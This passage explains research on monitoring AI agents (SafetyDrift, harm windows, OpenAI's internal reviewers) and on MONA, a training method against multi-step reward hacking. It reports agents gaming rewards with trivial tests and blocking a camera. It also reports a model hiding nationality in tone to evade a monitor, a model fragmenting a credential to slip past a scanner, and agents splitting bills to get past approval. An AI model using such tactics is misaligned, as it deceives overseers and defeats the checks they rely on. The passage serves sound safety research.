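The shop's refund rule would need only a few of these fields. The action shows whether the agent promised a refund or issued one, the object identifies the order, and the sequence of events lets the monitor count the actions since the promise. A limit of five days instead of five actions would also need the timestamp. Because a call to the refund tool can fail, the monitor would use the two state fields to check whether the money had moved.

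If outsiders can write to an agent's history, a monitor should not base a verdict on any entry without proof of where that entry came from.

### Safe steps that add up to harm

The monitors described so far need someone to state the forbidden pattern in advance. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) instead try to estimate where a run is heading. In one of their examples, an agent that is supposed to summarise customer feedback reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails them to the team. Each step is plausible, but together they leak personal data.

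The system summarises the past in three values: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can rise but never fall. Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Accessing credentials alone is rated "elevated", but following it with an irreversible network request raises the level to "violated".

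Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and counted how often an agent moved from one level to another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next level depends only on the current one. From "mild", an agent stayed there 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation on the next step was 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

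0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

It is 46% within five steps. The model also implies that every agent that runs forever will eventually commit a violation.

The average combines kinds of task with very different risks. In research and communication tasks, an agent had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps at the "mild" level and a 97% chance at "elevated". Dhodapkar and Pishori call such levels points of no return. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. Their monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each kind of task, and it intervenes when the predicted risk passes a threshold.

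| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift also warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance. The kind of task alone may account for nearly all of these results. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the other 157. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have detected 97% of all violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that following an agent's steps improves the prediction.

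The definition of a violation is also coarse. The system doesn't read the contents of emails, so it can count an email as a leak even if the agent removed all personal data first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate in communication tasks.

### When to intervene

A warning several steps ahead leaves time to intervene, but it may come before the agent has done anything wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

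In one trace from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would disrupt a run that was still harmless, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late to keep the data from the attacker. The window between commitment and harm was typically ten messages long when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, but only two when the harmful instruction came from a tool result. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at separating harmful from harmless runs, but all 17 set-ups tested were poor at timing their first alarm when the task was split up.

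SafetyDrift's monitor can raise an alarm at the "mild" level, which an agent reaches just by reading a sensitive file. Many of these alarms would probably be too early by the standard of the harm window. Whether that matters depends on what the alarm does. A reminder does little harm, so it can come early, as MENTOR's do. Blocking an action or stopping a run needs stronger evidence, but waiting for certainty is reasonable only if the next step can be undone.

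### Monitoring inside OpenAI

AI companies face the same choices with their own agents. In March 2026, Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI used a model to review its internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session ended. Such a review can cover a whole run, but it comes too late to stop any of the actions in that run.

A month later, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described a reviewer that works during the run. OpenAI's coding agent operates in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. The coding agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and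 asked the user in the other three. People had to intervene far less often, but the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox went ahead without approval.

By July, OpenAI considered decisions about single actions insufficient for agents that work for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had paused internal access to one such model after a series of unwanted actions. The model had once split a login credential into fragments and rejoined them later so that a scanner never found the complete credential. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the entire trajectory and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

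OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers before human responders take over: activation probes, which read a model's internal activity; a model-based reviewer; an investigative agent; and an automated investigation. This list alone doesn't show whether the model-based reviewer judges single actions or whole runs. The July account explicitly states that at least one of the company's monitors judges whole runs.

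## Approving each step on purpose: the case against rewarding whole trajectories

Most remedies so far let the evaluator read more of the run and then train the agent on the total reward. But an agent that maximises total reward will use any sequence of actions that scores well, including ones nobody thought to forbid.

Suppose the office approves bills under €1,000 automatically, and a manager reads the larger ones. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each bill it pays with approval, and it discovers that it can split a doubtful €5,000 bill into six small requests. Every payment follows an approval, so the run satisfies ¬pay W approve. Someone could add a rule against splitting bills, but only after noticing that the agent does it.

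Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA*. The agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are far more sequences than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and long plans can lead to situations that no evaluator has seen. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Go has an exact reward, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles experts. When the reward is imperfect, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether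 a baffling strategy that scores well is good or exploits a flaw.

### Cutting the path from later rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action that maximises

reward now + γ × (expected return from the next state onwards)

The second term passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces it:

reward now + approval now

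The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the office agent submits its request in one step and earns 1 in the next if it can pay the whole bill. A single honest request succeeds 60% of the time, and splitting the bill always succeeds. The overseer doesn't recognise the trick but finds six small requests slightly odd. With γ = 0.9, the agent compares these values:

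| Request | Overseer's score | Later reward, discounted | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest request | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| Six small requests | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The ordinary agent learns to split the bill and the MONA agent doesn't, although the same overseer gives them the same scores. If the overseer scored the two requests equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and the agent might keep whatever habit it had before training.

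Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones. These include the approval itself, so the agent still gains by making an action look better than it is.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which hacking increases the reward. In the first two, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each run had two steps. The two training methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether the second reward influenced the first step.

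In one experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned the higher reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate tests that covered the problem properly.

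In the loan application task, the agent had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly that level, and the ordinary agent exceeded it.

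A monitor penalised any reference to nationality but found almost none in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same teacher's finances favourably if she was Welsh and doubtfully if she was English. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

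**A camera and two boxes.** On a small grid, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. An agent could instead block the camera and push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for neural-network agents from the results released with the original code:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
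|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that uses tables of values, but took these figures from the released data, so they are not an independent replication. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to retrain an agent that had started out hacking every time.

The environments make hacking unusually easy to learn, and ordinary training does not always produce it. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions and could have gained by taking turns to win cheaply. During ordinary training they tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high spending limit, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues consider this result inconclusive and suspect problems with the training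 set-up.

### When the overseer has poor foresight

A MONA agent depends on the overseer for all its foresight. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues first used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that pushed in exactly one box, and then added random noise. As the noise increased, the short-sighted agent did the task less consistently.

Letting the agent optimise over a longer horizon, meaning more steps, usually improved performance but also made hacking more likely. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon worked well without any hacking. That horizon could be longer when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible cannot know how many steps they take, and so would have to guess the horizon cautiously.

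Heath replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Approval was calculated as the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. Somebody has to recognise hacking to train such classifiers, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. The pilot is therefore little evidence of whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer.

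Basing approval on results would improve the overseer's foresight, but it can also bring back the hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each run and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model's decision. Expert forecasts carry a similar risk, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary.

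According to Farquhar and colleagues, approval is safest when the overseer asks whether the action would help with the overseer's own plan. This is also the most restrictive kind of approval. They think it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the action is, assuming the agent carries on from there, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one.

### How much performance would this cost?

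In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the true value of each action's consequences under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If it equals their value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who could supply these values for a difficult task would already know a lot about how to do it.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* makes this criticism of essentially the same idea. In its version, an overseer audits a proposed action, such as an email, before anyone carries it out, and training changes only the thinking that led to the proposal. According to the essay, this avoids accidentally rewarding harmful behaviour in the outside world, but would probably make highly capable AI perform much worse, perhaps so much worse that it could do nothing significant. The essay also argues that an agent with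 hours of private thinking before each proposal could still learn to plan and to anticipate its auditors.

A related objection is that the short horizon may matter less than it seems. For any fixed approval function A, a designer can construct the reward

A(this state, this action) − γ × (highest A available in the next state)

An ordinary agent that maximises the long-run total of this reward prefers the same actions as a MONA agent that maximises A. So if A came from an overseer who had already learned to value the results of a hack, optimising one step at a time would not help. The protection comes from combining a short horizon with approval that does not depend on what the agent's actions achieve.

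Farquhar and colleagues accept that training with MONA will usually produce less measured reward than ordinary training, and that it would probably not produce a move like AlphaGo's. In 2025 they recommended better monitoring first, and advised against using MONA on the systems of the time except where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

### Supervising reasoning steps

Researchers had already compared rewarding steps with rewarding results in mathematics. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer, while *process supervision* scores each step of the written reasoning. The difference matters because bad reasoning can produce a correct answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4.

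*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports that outcome supervision was an efficient way to get correct answers, but correct reasoning required process supervision or an approximation of it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), process supervision produced better reward models than outcome supervision at every amount of data tested, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The paper cautions that its math problems may exaggerate the weakness of checking only final answers, because wrong reasoning often reaches the right answer by chance.

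Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution from a given step several times, and the share of attempts that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score. LeanPRM instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

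Scoring a step by its completions can misjudge whether the step is correct. If a model makes an arithmetic slip but usually corrects it two lines later, the slip gets a high score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) mentions both this problem and the amount of computation that so many completions require. Its alternative is to train a model to label each step and then predict whether the final answer is correct, rewarding only that prediction. A model with four billion parameters learned to check steps well from just 3,200 solutions with outcome labels.

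*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when agents act in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome. Step rewards based on these estimates can reintroduce the dependence on results that MONA tries to remove.

Process supervision also normally leaves the agent's horizon unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward for a solution of T steps as a sum:

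r₁(step 1) + r₂(steps 1 to 2) + … + r_T(steps 1 to T)

The reward for each step can take all the earlier steps into account, but an agent trained on the sum of these rewards can still benefit from an early step that raises the scores of later ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' first two experiments, the ordinary agents received a reward for each step and still learned to hack.

Step-level reward models have weaknesses of their own. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that changes of style rarely affected the scores, as one would hope, but that the models often missed corrupted logic. Deliberate attacks could also raise the scores of invalid solutions. They conclude that current models detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. MONA would not solve this, because a fluent but invalid step is a single-step hack.

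Many developers therefore combine both kinds of reward. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that judges long answers earns a reward for using tools only if its final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools even if its judgment was wrong, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgment. Combining rewards is practical when a program can check the outcome reliably, but it loses MONA's protection when that check has a flaw.

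### The evaluator's view and the agent's horizon

A designer can set how much of the history the evaluator reads separately from how many future rewards influence the agent's choice. The case for judging whole trajectories is mostly about the first setting and the case for MONA is about the second, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| | Agent optimised for one step | Agent optimised for the whole run |
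|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator reads one step** | A chatbot trained on ratings of isolated replies | The toy boat that kept scoring on one tile |
| **Evaluator reads the history** | MONA with an overseer who reads the history | Reward machines and AgentLTL's compliance score |

An overseer who reads the history can enforce the payment rule while rewarding one step at a time. For example, the overseer could use these scores:

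| History so far | Idle | Get approval | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Approved, bill unpaid | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bill paid with approval | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will get approval, then pay, then idle, as long as it remembers enough to know which row it is in, as the coffee robot does.

The overseer supplies the foresight by giving a reward of 1 for getting approval. If the overseer gave 0 instead, an ordinary agent would still seek approval, because paying the bill later would be worth 0.9 to it. A MONA agent would have no reason to prefer seeking approval to idling, so it might never pay the bill.

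The same approach works for consistency, since a judge who reads the conversation can score each new statement against the earlier ones. It can also handle a promise without a deadline. A runtime monitor can never report such a promise as broken while the run continues, but an overseer can give a lower score to each step that delays keeping it without good reason.

The overseer may still approve every step if each looks sensible in advance and the harm comes only from their combination. The overseer also can't consider a payment that is missing from the trace. The agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, it could write a program that just lists the answers to the tests. Smaller steps leave less room for this, but they give the overseer more steps to judge.

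MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in some other way could still pursue it over many steps. A monitor that reads the whole run might detect this, and its verdicts don't have to be used as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn against using them that way in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.
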